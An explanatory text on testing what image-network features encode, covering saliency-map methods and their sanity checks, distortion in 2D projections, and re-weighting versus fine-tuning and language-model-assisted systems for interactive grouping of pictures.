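Random groupings can help the user judge how impressive a high weight is. She has a program divide the same six pictures differently, for example with two stags and a hind in one group. Six pictures can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, so she can compare the real grouping with nine false ones. If the false groupings produce top weights just as high, the high weight is not evidence that the feature encodes antlers. Six pictures make a crude test, because the real grouping would rank first by chance one time in ten. With eight pictures, there are 35 ways to form two groups of four, which brings that chance below the usual threshold of one in twenty.

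She can also repeat the session with other stags and hinds. If two unrelated sessions each picked three features at random, their lists would overlap less than 2 per cent of the time, so chance would be an unlikely explanation if d_244 came up again. Some features may rank highly in almost any session because their values are unusually spread out, but grouping images at random should reveal them. Neither check can rule out that the feature encodes another property that accompanies antlers throughout the collection. To test that, she needs pictures from another source, preferably with stags in summer and hinds in autumn.

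To test whether d_244 is the only feature that follows antlers, she can fix its weight at zero and drag the same pictures again. If the unmoved stags still come together, other features carry information about antlers too. She can also apply a random rotation to all the features to test whether individual features matter at all. The rotation leaves the equal-weights map unchanged, so if the same drags still group the unmoved stags just as well, the original features had no special link to antlers.

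The most direct test is to change one thing and leave the rest alone. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) argues that labels based on a feature's top pictures rest on correlation. It instead gives a blank white image to a model that can describe pictures, increases the activation of one feature inside the model, and has the model describe what it detects. ResNet-18 can't describe pictures, but the user can edit the photographs. She can erase the antlers from a stag, fill in the background and compute d_244 again. If the value drops to the level of the hinds, the antlers were responsible for it, rather than the neck or the season. She should also erase a patch of the same size elsewhere in the picture to check whether any edit lowers the value.

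## How far can the saliency maps and the 2D layout be trusted?

Editing photographs to find out what a feature responds to is slow. Han and colleagues' system offers a quicker check. After each update, the user can open any picture's saliency map, where bright areas are supposed to show what the new weights emphasise.

### From weights back to pixels

The method adapts *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016), which was designed for debugging networks that steer self-driving cars. A network's late layers contain little that is irrelevant to the result, but their grids are coarse. Its early layers have fine grids full of irrelevant detail. VisualBackProp multiplies the two, so fine detail survives only where the late layers also respond. It is fast because it reuses values the network has already computed and needs no gradients. It takes about 2 milliseconds per image, compared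 with 25 for the established method its developers compared it with.

Han and colleagues added the feature weights at the start:

1. Multiply each of the last layer's 512 channels by the weight of its feature.
2. Average the weighted channels cell by cell, which leaves one grid of 7 by 7 values.
3. Enlarge this grid to the size of the previous layer's channels, using a filter made up entirely of ones.
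4. Average the previous layer's channels, without weights, and multiply the two grids cell by cell.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 down to the pixels.

Each feature is the average of one channel, so each channel has one weight. Multiplying a feature by its weight has the same effect as multiplying all 49 values in the channel by that weight.

As a formula, the brightness of pixel $i$ is

$$\theta(i) = c\,\gamma(i) \sum_{P} \prod_{e \in P} a_e, \qquad a_e = \begin{cases} a(v) & \text{before the last layer} \\ a(v)\,w_k & \text{in the last layer} \end{cases}$$

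Here $\gamma(i)$ is the value of the pixel and $c$ is a constant. Each path $P$ runs from the pixel to the last layer, passing through one unit per layer. Each step $e$ on the path leads to a unit $v$ with output $a(v)$. The weight of the channel where the path ends is $w_k$. A pixel is bright if many paths connect it through strongly active units to heavily weighted channels.

The formula leaves out the network's filter weights. Bojarski and colleagues derive a more exact measure that includes them, then argue that the difference is small when the filters are small. This argument is loose because filters also contain negative weights, so a pixel can lower a feature's value and still be bright in the saliency map.

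The user's drags also affect the saliency map less than its sharp outlines suggest. The learned weights are used only in step 1. The finished map is therefore a sum of 49 fixed pictures, one for each cell of the 7-by-7 grid, and new weights change only how much each picture contributes. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, each cell corresponds to a 32-by-32 patch. Any finer detail comes from the earlier layers and would look much the same with random weights.

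### People, mouths and Grad-CAM

In the horse scenario, Han and colleagues compared saliency maps from before and after the drag. In two pictures of a horse with a person, the bright area was mainly on the horse at first, and the person became brighter after the update. In two pictures of a horse alone, the emphasis shifted a little but stayed on the whole horse. When they sorted animals by whether their mouths were open, a shark's body became dimmer and a snake's mouth became brighter, while the maps of a shark and a snake with closed mouths hardly changed.

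The researchers chose these few examples and judged them by eye. The result for people still makes it less likely that the new weights had merely picked up a yard or a fence in the background, because a person can fill several patches. A saddle is harder to rule out, since it may share a patch with the rider. A snake's mouth may fit inside a single patch, in which case the weights can't brighten it without brightening the rest of the head.

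Han and colleagues also tried a better-known method, Grad-CAM. It uses gradients, which measure how much a score $S$ would change if a value in the network changed slightly. With $A_k(u)$ for the value of channel $k$ in cell $u$, Grad-CAM computes

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{49} \sum_{u} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(u)}, \qquad G(u) = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u)\Big)$$

and displays the grid $G$ over the picture. They found that it did well on images with several objects but "falls flat when searching for specific image features", and they wanted finer detail. (Earlier in the same paper, they credit Grad-CAM with fine-grained explanations and say that it has trouble with multiple occurrences.)

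The two methods may differ less than this suggests. A natural way to give Grad-CAM the learned weights is to use the weighted sum of the features as the score $S$. Each $\alpha_k$ is then $w_k/49$, and $G$ is the same 7-by-7 grid as in step 2, apart from overall brightness. Both methods would pick out the same patches, and the finer detail that Han and colleagues preferred would come entirely from steps that don't depend on the user's drags.

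### Bright features that add no distance

A picture's saliency map depends on its own feature values, but its position in the 2D layout depends on how it differs from other pictures. If a heavily weighted feature has the same value in two pictures, it adds nothing to the distance between them, but it can still appear bright in both saliency maps.

Suppose a network has two features, antlers with a weight of 0.9 and forest with a weight of 0.1. A feature's share of the brightness in the 7-by-7 grid is its weight times its value, divided by the total for the picture.

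| Photograph | Antlers value | Forest value | Brightness due to antlers | Brightness due to forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag in a forest | 5 | 4 | 92% | 8% |
| Stag in a meadow | 5 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Hind in a forest | 0 | 4 | 0% | 100% |

By Han and colleagues' distance formula, the two stags are 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 apart. All of this distance comes from the forest, although antlers dominate both saliency maps. The stag and the hind in the forest are 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 apart, entirely because of antlers. The hind has no antlers, so her map shows only trees and would mislead a user who wanted to know why she is so far from the stag.

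The pictures of a horse alone have the same problem. They differ from the others in having no person, which a bright area can't show. The maps from before the drag are no easier to interpret. With equal weights, they show where the 512 channels are strongest on average. Han and colleagues infer from them that the first projection placed pictures mainly by animal. This may well be true, but the animals could be just as bright even if they hadn't affected the distances.

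A saliency map for a pair of pictures would avoid this. To compare picture $i$ with picture $j$, the program would multiply channel $k$ of picture $i$ by $w_k^2(x_{ik} - x_{jk})$ instead of $w_k$, then swap $i$ and $j$ to make the map for picture $j$. The averages of the two resulting grids add up to the squared distance between the pictures. For the stag and the hind in the forest, the only bright area would be the stag's antlers, and the stag's grid would average 20.25, which is 4.5 squared. For the two stags, the only bright area would be the trees behind the first one.

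### Sanity checks

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned, because people tend to see an outlined bird as an explanation of the answer "bird". *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some saliency maps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image and needs no training.

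"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests of whether a saliency method depends on what a network has learned. The first replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting from the last layer, and redraws the maps. The second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels. A method that passes should give clearly different maps in both cases. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's output by Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

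Adebayo and colleagues did not test VisualBackProp, Han and colleagues report no such test of their weighted version, and no one else appears to have published one. Guided Grad-CAM's failure is concerning because the weighted method also multiplies a coarse grid by finer ones that depend much less on the question. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients, the structure of the image still dominated the result. VisualBackProp's formula also includes the pixel value, as $\gamma(i)$.

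Later work makes a failed test harder to interpret. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that channels with large values are likely to keep contributing strongly even when all the layers above them are random, so an accurate saliency map should stay partly the same. Maps of pure noise score very well because they never resemble each other. Guided Backpropagation did badly when they randomized the network, but it did better than plain gradients when they blurred the brightest parts of the image and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomization only as a yes-or-no test, not to rank methods. The choice of task also affects the result. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021).

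*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing the randomization checks necessary but not sufficient. *Playing the network backward* (2026) again found gradients and Grad-CAM among the methods most sensitive to randomization on CNNs, but warns that this does not make them faithful to the network's calculation. Tests that cover up parts of the image are limited too, because their results depend on how large the covered pieces are and what replaces them (*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, 2026).

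*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) also points out that a saliency map can highlight the right object and still be unfaithful, if the model relies on something that usually accompanies the object. In the horse pictures, the map might highlight the person even though most of the distance came from the saddle.

The easiest test of the weighted method would be to shuffle the learned weights among the 512 channels and redraw the maps, repeating this several times. If the person brightens just as much with shuffled weights, the brightening is not evidence of what the system learned from the drag. The user could also blur the brightest patches and recompute the feature vector. If those patches matter, blurring them should reduce the picture's weighted distance to the pictures that show only horses by more than blurring other patches of the same size does.

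### What a flat map loses

The projection needs checking too, because it fits distances from 512 dimensions into two. In *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 papers on why maps like these mislead people and sorted the causes into eight problems. One is that a map may not reflect what the analyst already knows. Dragging is meant to fix this, but it does not remove the other seven, which include distortion that Jeon and colleagues consider inevitable.

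Flattening a globe shows the two ways a 2D layout can go wrong. Squashing the globe puts places from opposite sides on top of each other. On a map of images, these would be false neighbours, which are close together on the map but not in the feature space. Cutting the globe open along the Pacific instead sends Alaska and Siberia to opposite edges, which makes them missing neighbours. A group of images can be split in the same way. *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026) notes that most quality measures, including stress, do not distinguish between these two errors.

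Like the five animal classes, four pictures that are all equally far apart can't be placed exactly on a flat map. If each is 1 away from the other three in the weighted feature space, the best flat arrangement is a square with sides of 0.85 and diagonals of 1.21, which has a stress of 0.17. Pictures at opposite corners then look about 40 per cent further apart than pictures on the same side, although the distances in the feature space are equal.

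To compare maps, a user can divide the stress by the sum of the squared feature distances, much as Han and colleagues do in inverse WMDS. Here the sum is 6, so the normalized stress is 0.029. But if a program doubles the size of the map to fill the screen, the same calculation gives 1.0, even though the map's shape hasn't changed. *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (2025) is about this problem. Users should therefore compute the stress from the positions that WMDS produced, before any resizing.

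Stress also weights long distances more heavily. An error of 10 per cent in a distance of 10 adds a hundred times as much to the sum as the same percentage error in a distance of 1. WMDS may therefore get the broad layout right but misplace close neighbours, which users tend to look at when they ask why two pictures are together. Two other measures assess neighbours directly: trustworthiness falls when the map has false neighbours, and continuity falls when neighbours are missing. The user has to choose how many neighbours count. Steadiness and cohesiveness are a similar pair for whole clusters.

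### Scores on the map and in the feature space

Grossmann, Gröller and Waldner (2022) write in *Concept splatters* that such maps are probably most often used to show whether a network has learned to tell categories apart. In their example, ten kinds of clothing formed only four clusters, and some bags and trousers lay near the dresses, perhaps because all were long and narrow. They take overlapping groups as a possible sign that the network can't distinguish them. But flattening the feature space to two dimensions can also cause overlap, and a clear gap on the map may be much smaller in the feature space.

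The silhouette score that Han and colleagues used has this weakness because they computed it from positions on the map. Suppose the four pictures above belong to two classes of two. All the feature distances are equal, so the classes are not separated and the adjusted score in the feature space is 0. On the square, the adjusted score is 0.34 if pictures of the same class share a side and −0.59 if they are at opposite corners, even though both arrangements have the same stress.

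In a large collection, such accidents partly cancel out, but flattening can also exaggerate a real difference. Suppose pictures of different classes are 1.05 apart instead of 1. The adjusted score in the feature space is about 0.10. The best flat arrangement is a rectangle of 0.86 by 0.91 with each class on one of the shorter sides. Its score is 0.40, so a 5 per cent difference looks like moderate separation on the map.

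The same data can also produce different scores on different maps. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) gives an example with UMAP, another method for drawing such maps. Two runs with the same settings gave one class different silhouette scores, because in one run another class split it in two.

Jeon and colleagues distinguish measures that compare a map with the original data from "perceptual metrics", which use only the pattern on the map. A silhouette score computed on the map is a perceptual metric. It suits someone sorting pictures, because she works with the map she sees. Someone studying the network should compute the score again from the weighted distances between feature vectors, using only pictures she has not moved. A score from the original data can't reflect the settings used to draw the map, which is an advantage for her purpose, although *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* raises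 it as an objection.

The score will often be lower in the feature space than on the map, because pictures of the same class differ on many features that a flat map can't show. She should therefore compare it with the score for equal weights in the same space, not with Han and colleagues' ideal of 1. Comparing the two maps would be less reliable, because re-weighting changes the distortion as well as the distances. Equal weights spread the differences between pictures over 512 features, and a flat map loses much of this information. If an update puts nearly all the weight on one or two features, a flat map can show almost all of the weighted differences. The second map may then look better organised partly because it is more accurate.

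For a single puzzling picture, she can list its ten nearest neighbours by weighted distance and count how many are also among its ten nearest on the map. This would have been a good first step with the two misplaced three-seed pods, because it would have shown whether the features or the flattening to 2D had put them among the two-seed pods. The features probably did, since the pods form a line on the map, which suggests that a few features dominated and that flattening lost little information.

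## What does it mean when re-weighting fails, and what can replace it?

Re-weighting has had mixed results on one small task, separating animals with open mouths from animals with closed ones. Han and colleagues reported success in 2023. A year later, Lin and colleagues tried the same task with the same network, ResNet-18, and concluded that re-weighting could not do it.

### Open and closed mouths

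Han and colleagues dragged six of the animal photographs from their horse scenario: one snake, one shark and one eagle with open mouths, and one of each with closed mouths. On the new map all the open-mouthed animals were together, including two sharks that nobody had dragged. The researchers judged the map by eye and gave no score.

Lin and colleagues used only photographs of sharks and snakes. In their first test, they dragged 16 of 20 photographs, putting eight animals with open mouths in one corner and eight with closed mouths in the opposite corner. Each group had four sharks and four snakes, so the kind of animal could not explain the grouping. But the re-weighted map was almost a line, with most of the sharks in the top half and most of the snakes in the bottom half. The open-mouthed sharks lay along the top, but the snakes were in no useful order. A simulated user then repeated the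 task ten times with 40 photographs, ten for each combination of animal and mouth, and it was hard to raise the adjusted silhouette score above 0.3 by re-weighting.

The results are more compatible than the conclusions drawn from them. The only undragged pictures behind the 2023 success were of two sharks, and re-weighting also partly sorted the sharks in 2024. Neither test shows re-weighting moving an undragged picture of an open-mouthed snake to the right place. Perhaps ResNet-18's features distinguish open from closed mouths in sharks but hardly at all in snakes.

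Average pooling could explain such a difference. A shark's mouth photographed from the front may fill several of a channel's 49 cells, while a snake's mouth may fit inside one and barely change the average. Using the highest of the 49 values instead of the average could test this without changing the network.

### Four explanations for a failed map

The user can conclude little from a failed map until she knows why it failed. There are at least four possible reasons, and each would lead her to a different conclusion about the network.

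Re-weighting may fail because the feature vectors lack the necessary information. Average pooling, for example, removes most of the information about where an object is in the picture.

The information may be there but spread across several features, so that only a combination of them follows the concept.

Other differences between pictures may outweigh a difference in the concept. If one feature follows the concept perfectly but all 512 have equal weights and similar spreads, that feature accounts for only about 0.2 per cent of the average squared distance between two pictures. Re-weighting fixes this unless the stronger difference affects the same feature, because a higher weight then amplifies both.

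Finally, the user may have conveyed the grouping badly. She may have forgotten to select some pictures, chosen pictures that share an accidental property, or moved too few to determine the weights. In that case, we can't infer anything about the network from the failure. The simulated user in the mouth task always selected the right pictures and supplied exact distances, which rules out most of these mistakes, but it may still have moved too few pictures.

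A researcher could tell these explanations apart with a few hundred labelled photographs. She would fit a linear classifier to some of the photographs and test it on the rest, then do the same with feature weights. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a positive or negative number, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

| Result on photographs not used for fitting | Likely explanation |
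|---|---|
| The linear classifier fails | The information is absent, or no weighted sum of the features can express it |
| The classifier works, but feature weights fitted to the same photographs fail | The concept depends on a combination of features |
| Those feature weights work, but weights from the user's drags fail | The drags conveyed the concept badly |
| Weights from the drags work, but equal weights fail | Other differences swamped the concept, and re-weighting solved the problem |

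Forty photographs are too few for this because a linear classifier with 512 features can almost always split them into any two groups, even random ones. A perfect fit to the training photographs therefore doesn't show that the classifier has learned a real distinction.

Lin and colleagues report no such test. Re-weighting scored low on these photographs, but ResNet-18's features may still contain information about mouths.

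### A difference that no weights can bring out

A small example shows how the features can contain a concept that re-weighting cannot reach. Suppose a network has two features, and four photographs have these values:

- open-mouthed snake: (2, 1)
- open-mouthed shark: (5, 4)
- closed-mouthed snake: (1, 2)
- closed-mouthed shark: (4, 5)

Both features are 3 higher for a shark than for a snake with its mouth in the same position. Opening the mouth has a smaller effect, raising the first feature and lowering the second. Subtracting the second feature from the first gives 1 for either animal with its mouth open and −1 with it closed, so the two features together are enough to tell whether the mouth is open.

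The weighted distance cannot use this subtraction. With *DeepVA*'s formula, the squared distances are as follows.

| Pair | Mouths | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Open snake and open shark | same | $9w_1 + 9w_2$ |
| Closed snake and closed shark | same | $9w_1 + 9w_2$ |
| Open snake and closed snake | different | $w_1 + w_2$ |
| Open shark and closed shark | different | $w_1 + w_2$ |
| Open snake and closed shark | different | $4w_1 + 16w_2$ |
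| Open shark and closed snake | different | $16w_1 + 4w_2$ |

Whatever the weights, the open-mouthed snake is three times as far from the open-mouthed shark as from the closed-mouthed snake, unless both weights are zero, which puts all four pictures on the same spot. Grouping by mouth never gets an adjusted silhouette score above −0.61, the value for equal weights. The map always has snakes at one end and sharks at the other, much like the one Lin and colleagues got from real photographs. This shows that such a map can occur even when the features contain the concept, though it doesn't prove that mouths work this way in ResNet-18.

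A more flexible distance would solve the problem without changing the network. If two pictures differ by $a$ on the first feature and by $b$ on the second, the program could use

$$D^2 = w_1 a^2 + w_2 b^2 + 2c\,ab$$

where $c$ is an extra weight for the combination. With $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and $c = -1$, this is $(a - b)^2$. The distance is then 0 between animals with the same mouth position and 2 between animals with different ones.

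With 512 features, this distance needs 131,328 weights: one for each feature and a $c$ for each of the 130,816 pairs of features. The user would have to move 514 pictures before the distances between them outnumbered the weights. With only a handful of drags, many different combinations of weights could fit by accident, so failure would be rarer and success less informative.

### Retraining the network

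Lin and colleagues changed the feature vectors instead. Their system, *ImageSI*, looks the same to the user, who drags pictures into groups and clicks to update the map. But the program then fine-tunes ResNet-18 by adjusting the numbers in its filters, computes new feature vectors for all the pictures, and draws the map with ordinary MDS.

Fine-tuning needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the current network fits the user's arrangement. *ImageSI* offers two. One is the stress from inverse WMDS with different unknowns:

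$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in M}} \big( \lVert y_i^* - y_j^* \rVert - \lVert f_\theta(I_i) - f_\theta(I_j) \rVert \big)^2$$

Here $I_i$ is an image, $f_\theta(I_i)$ is its feature vector, and $\theta$ is all the numbers in the network's filters. As before, $M$ is the set of moved images and $y_i^*$ is the position the user gave image $i$. This loss uses every distance on the map, so it suits arrangements where the distances matter, such as pods placed in order of ripeness.

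The other is a triplet loss, which only considers groups. The program takes each moved picture in turn as an anchor $a$. It picks a random positive example $p$ from the moved pictures within a set distance of the anchor on the map, and a random negative example $n$ from those beyond a second set distance. The loss over $T$ such triplets is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big( d(a_t, p_t) - d(a_t, n_t) + \delta,\; 0 \big)$$

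where $d$ is the distance between feature vectors and $\delta$ is a margin. Suppose the margin is 1 and the anchor is an open-mouthed shark. If it is 5 away from an open-mouthed snake and 3 away from a closed-mouthed shark, the loss is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3. If training changes these distances to 3 and 4, the loss is zero, and this triplet no longer affects the network. The snake doesn't have to come any closer. This probably explains why, on the map for the triplet loss, sharks and snakes still formed separate areas within each mouth group.

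On the 20 photographs of sharks and snakes, Lin and colleagues report adjusted scores of 0.458 for re-weighting, 0.679 for the distance loss and 0.653 for the triplet loss. The triplet map separated open-mouthed from closed-mouthed animals cleanly, while the distance map had three animals on the wrong side despite its higher score. A third version, in which the network outputs map positions directly, scored highest at 0.683, although about five closed-mouthed animals overlapped with the open-mouthed ones. Small differences in this score are a poor guide to which map is better. The program had also trained on 16 of the 20 pictures it was scored on.

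The simulations used larger collections and covered three other tasks. The table gives the highest average score each method reached as the simulated user moved more pictures. In each task, both fine-tuned versions had the same lowest score, probably that of the map before any training.

| Task | Probable starting score | Re-weighting | Distance loss | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open or closed mouth | 0.008 | about 0.3 | 0.599 | 0.544 |
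| One horse, several horses, or horse with person | 0.225 | 0.253 | 0.503 | 0.612 |
| Maturity of pods | 0.219 | 0.313 | 0.751 | 0.850 |
| Number of seeds in pods | 0.038 | 0.113 | 0.469 | 0.550 |

Re-weighting improved the map most for mouths. For horses, the score ended barely above its probable starting value and was 0.074 at its worst, so learning weights from a few pictures seems to have made the map worse. The results for pods are also far less encouraging than the maps Han and colleagues got by hand. Some of the difference may come from the score, which gives no credit for a line of pods in the right order, but this hardly explains the small gain for maturity, where the aim was three separate groups.

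A fine-tuned network also retains the effects of earlier drags, which helps when the user is correcting a few mistakes but can interfere when she switches to a conflicting grouping. Han and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both warn of this, but neither team measured how much damage it does. The user could avoid it by reloading the original network before each unrelated task, but she would lose whatever the network had learned from her earlier drags.

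She also can't check the result with the saliency maps of Han and colleagues, because they depend on feature weights and *ImageSI* has none. Lin and colleagues suggest ordinary VisualBackProp as a substitute, which would show where the retrained network responds strongly but not what the drags changed.

### What a retrained network says about the original

ResNet-18 has about 11 million adjustable numbers, and the user supplies a few dozen pictures at most. The network can learn to put those pictures into almost any groups, so their positions after training don't show what it could distinguish before. The pictures the user didn't move are better evidence. If a network learns from 16 photographs to sort new ones by mouth, it probably already computed something useful in one of its layers, and training increased its effect on the final 512 numbers rather than teaching the network to detect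 mouths from scratch.

To test this explanation, the researcher could repeat the same training with a ResNet-18 whose filters contain random numbers. If this network sorts the unmoved pictures much worse, the original training on ImageNet must have contributed something. She could also repeat the training with randomly chosen groups to find out how high a score the method gets on the whole collection just by memorising the moved pictures.

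*Head2Toe* (2022) picks the most useful features from all the layers of a frozen network and trains only a linear classifier on them. Its accuracy on new tasks was competitive with fine-tuning and sometimes better. So when fine-tuning succeeds on a task, the original network may already have the necessary features in its earlier layers but not preserve them in the last one.

The same idea would work with dragging. Averaging the channels at the end of each of ResNet-18's four main stages gives 64 + 128 + 256 + 512 = 960 features. If inverse WMDS can separate unmoved pictures by mouth with these 960 features but not with the last 512, the information was in the original network's earlier stages. The user would have to compare the result with random groupings, because having nearly twice as many weights also makes it easier to find a separation by chance.

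Retraining makes more sense when the user doesn't care about the original network. *SpaceEditing* (Wei, Xia and colleagues, 2022) uses it to improve a classifier, and is one of the few systems in this field to have been tested with outsiders. An archaeologist spent up to 45 minutes rearranging photographs of Chinese bronzes from four periods, a deep-learning researcher sorted pictures of rubbish, and six graduate students sorted heads by the direction they faced. After each update, the program retrained a version of ResNet-18 to bring moved pictures closer to their new neighbours and further from some of their old ones. In all three cases, the classes had clearer boundaries and the classifier did better than after retraining without the user's edits.

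It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the users' knowledge, because the program already had the correct label for every training picture. It marked misclassified pictures with a pink box and showed roughly where they belonged, and both parts of its loss used the labels. A useful comparison would be a program that automatically moves each marked picture to the place indicated. If that worked equally well, the improvement would come from extra training on difficult pictures, which doesn't require an archaeologist's knowledge.

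### Asking a language model what the user means

Some groupings have no obvious visual pattern. Two photographs of people at a desk can look very similar even though one person is relaxed and the other is concentrating. Liu and colleagues built *CriterionSI* for such cases. It tries to put the user's criterion into words and then has a language model apply it to every picture.

The user drags one picture at a time. The program finds the three nearest pictures at its old position and the three nearest at its new one, and works out whether the move was mainly towards the new neighbours, away from the old ones, or both. It sends these pictures to a language model that can process images, which returns up to three possible criteria, each with a score. The program gives more weight to the new neighbours, since the old ones may be there only because of the previous layout. This partly answers the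 "with respect to what" problem.

A single drag is rarely enough to identify the criterion, so the program keeps a running score for each one. It adopts a criterion that has led consistently over three drags with a high enough score, and replaces it only if another builds up a lasting lead. In one simulated session, the early drags suggested social context, mood and age. The sixth drag grouped a picture of a man jumping with one of someone blowing bubbles, and the program adopted mood. At step 28, the language model rated "recreational activity" highest, with a score of 0.95, but one drag was not enough to change the criterion.

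Once the program has a stable criterion, the language model assigns every picture a value, such as "joyful". The program then changes the distances on the current map:

$$D_{ij}^{\text{new}} = D_{ij}^{\text{map}} \times \begin{cases} 0.7 & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ have the same value} \\ 1.3 & \text{if they have different values} \end{cases}$$

It adjusts some of these distances to fit the latest drag, and MDS redraws the map. Two pictures that were 10 units apart should now be 7 apart if they have the same mood and 13 if they don't. The changes accumulate, so if a flat map could match every target, five updates would turn 10 units into about 1.7 for a pair with the same mood and 37 for a pair with different moods.

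Liu and colleagues tested the system on 72 photographs of people, labelled joyful, focused or relaxed. At each of 40 steps, a simulated user dragged a new picture towards others with the same label. The table gives the final adjusted silhouette scores, averaged over three runs. The map's score started at about 0.

| Method | Information used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Re-weighting | Drags | about 0.1 |
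| *CriterionSI* | Drags, plus moods assigned by the language model | 0.44 |
| Prompt-based method | The criterion and the true moods, without drags | 0.65 |
| *CriterionSI* with true labels | Drags, plus the true moods | 0.84 |

*ImageSI* and *SpaceEditing* levelled off in the middle of the range. *CriterionSI* clearly beat the methods that used only drags. The jump from 0.44 to 0.84 suggests that its main difficulty was deciding which pictures were joyful, focused or relaxed, rather than discovering that the user was sorting by mood. The language model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast model from 2025, so a stronger one might do better, though it could not settle any disagreement people may have about whether someone at a desk looks focused or relaxed.

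The prompt-based method was the *CriterionSI* program without any dragging, given the word "mood" and the correct mood of every picture. The comparison with it shows that dragging adds something even when the labels are perfect, which is unsurprising, since the simulated user had moved 40 of the 72 pictures towards their correct groups by then. It doesn't show whether a user who already has mood in mind should drag pictures or just type the word, because Liu and colleagues give no score for the prompt-based method when it also uses the language model's imperfect labels.

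The simulated user never changed its criterion or made a mistake, whereas the system is meant for people who are still working out their criterion. The program also draws on a list of likely criteria, taken from the dataset's description or from a language model's summary of some pictures, which may make the right one easier to find. It still sometimes settles on a related criterion, such as body posture when the target was the action in the picture, which divides the pictures in much the same way. Liu and colleagues regard this as potentially informative, and it may be for someone exploring a collection, but someone who wants to know which concept a network represents may need to distinguish action from posture.

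The test also didn't include CNNs. All the methods started from EVA-CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match pictures with captions, so the low score for re-weighting applies to EVA-CLIP's features, not ResNet-18's. Liu and colleagues explain the low score by saying that re-weighting can only reshape visual similarity, but they don't test whether a linear classifier could predict mood from the same features.

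*CriterionSI*'s own score is even weaker evidence about the features it started from. The feature vectors determine the first map, and after that the program uses only distances on the current map, the drags and the language model's labels. With enough updates, it could probably separate moods even if the first layout were random.

The labels could still help someone who studies a network. Once the language model has named a criterion and applied it to a few hundred pictures, the researcher can check a sample by hand and use the rest to test, with a linear classifier, whether ResNet-18's original features encode that criterion. The criterion and labels would come from the drags and the language model, but the classifier's inputs would come only from the original network.

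### Group averages and written descriptions

Asking a language model about every picture becomes expensive in a large collection. *LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces* (2026), which works with documents, has the model write a description of each of the user's groups and then compare every remaining document with those descriptions. In *Scalable Semantic Steering of Embedding Projections*, Liu, Krokos and colleagues (2026) keep the descriptions but make only one request to the language model, however large the collection. For 5,000 articles, this reduced the cost from $32.35 to about 2.5 cents. The separation between groups was similar, but there was less detail within them.

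For pictures, the method uses CLIP, a model that turns both images and text into vectors in the same space. The program averages the vectors of the user's examples for a group, then combines this average with the vector of the written description to get the group's prototype. If a picture is similar enough to a prototype, the program moves the picture's vector towards it. The program then redraws the map from the changed vectors, without changing CLIP itself.

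Liu, Krokos and colleagues tried this on 2,583 photographs of 12 human actions, with five examples of each. The adjusted silhouette score rose by 0.20, partly because the program pulled pictures together. Of the other pictures, 70 per cent were most similar to the prototype of their own action, compared with about 8 per cent expected from picking an action at random. The 70 per cent reflects CLIP's original vectors, because the program compared pictures with prototypes before moving anything. The examples were a random sample from each labelled category, and a real user's choices may be less representative.

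ResNet-18 has no matching text model, so it can't use the descriptions, but averaging the examples works with any feature vectors. Averaging can also work where re-weighting can't. In the example with sharks and snakes, the open-mouthed animals average (3.5, 2.5) and the closed-mouthed ones average (2.5, 3.5). The open-mouthed snake at (2, 1) has a squared distance of 4.5 from the first average and 6.5 from the second, and the other three animals are also closer to their own group's average. If re-weighting fails, a user could therefore assign each picture they haven't moved to the nearer average and count how many are assigned correctly. This takes seconds and doesn't change the network.

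### Telling the encoder what to look for

Another approach is to specify the property before the model computes the feature vector. In *Training-free Conditional Image Embedding Framework Leveraging Large Vision Language Models*, Kawarada, Yamada and colleagues (2025) prompt a model that handles both pictures and text to describe a given aspect of an image, such as its colour, in one word. They use the model's internal values at the end of the prompt as the feature vector. This method needs no extra training and did better than CLIP at judging how similar two images are in the chosen respect. It could replace ResNet-18 on a map of moods or mouths, but the map would then show only how the new model represents images.

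Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, stay closer to an existing network. They freeze the parameters of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without text, and insert small layers between the existing ones so that a written prompt can influence the network's computation. The new layers have 21 million parameters and were trained on 2.28 million image-text pairs.

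To test the system, the researchers edited photographs of six kinds of scene so that each contained one of five small objects, such as a fruit bowl in a kitchen. Given one picture, the program had to find another of the same kind of scene with the same object. Using the original DINOv2 vectors, it picked a picture with the right object 44 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Adding a prompt that named the object raised this to 96 per cent. A prompt that named the wrong object gave only about 48 per cent, so the improvement depended on naming the right one.

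This is a clear case of swamping. The original vectors did better than chance, so they contained some information about the fruit bowl, but the kitchen dominated them. DINOv2's frozen layers may have already detected the bowl without passing much of that information to the final vector, or the added layers may have done much of the detection. A linear classifier trained on DINOv2's intermediate layers, without any prompt, would help distinguish these possibilities.

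## Does the grouping show what the network uses to make its decisions?

A network's features can contain information that has little or no effect on its answers. If a user can separate stags from hinds on the map, ResNet-18's 512 numbers must differ in some way between the two groups, but she still doesn't know whether ResNet-18 uses that difference when it labels a photograph.

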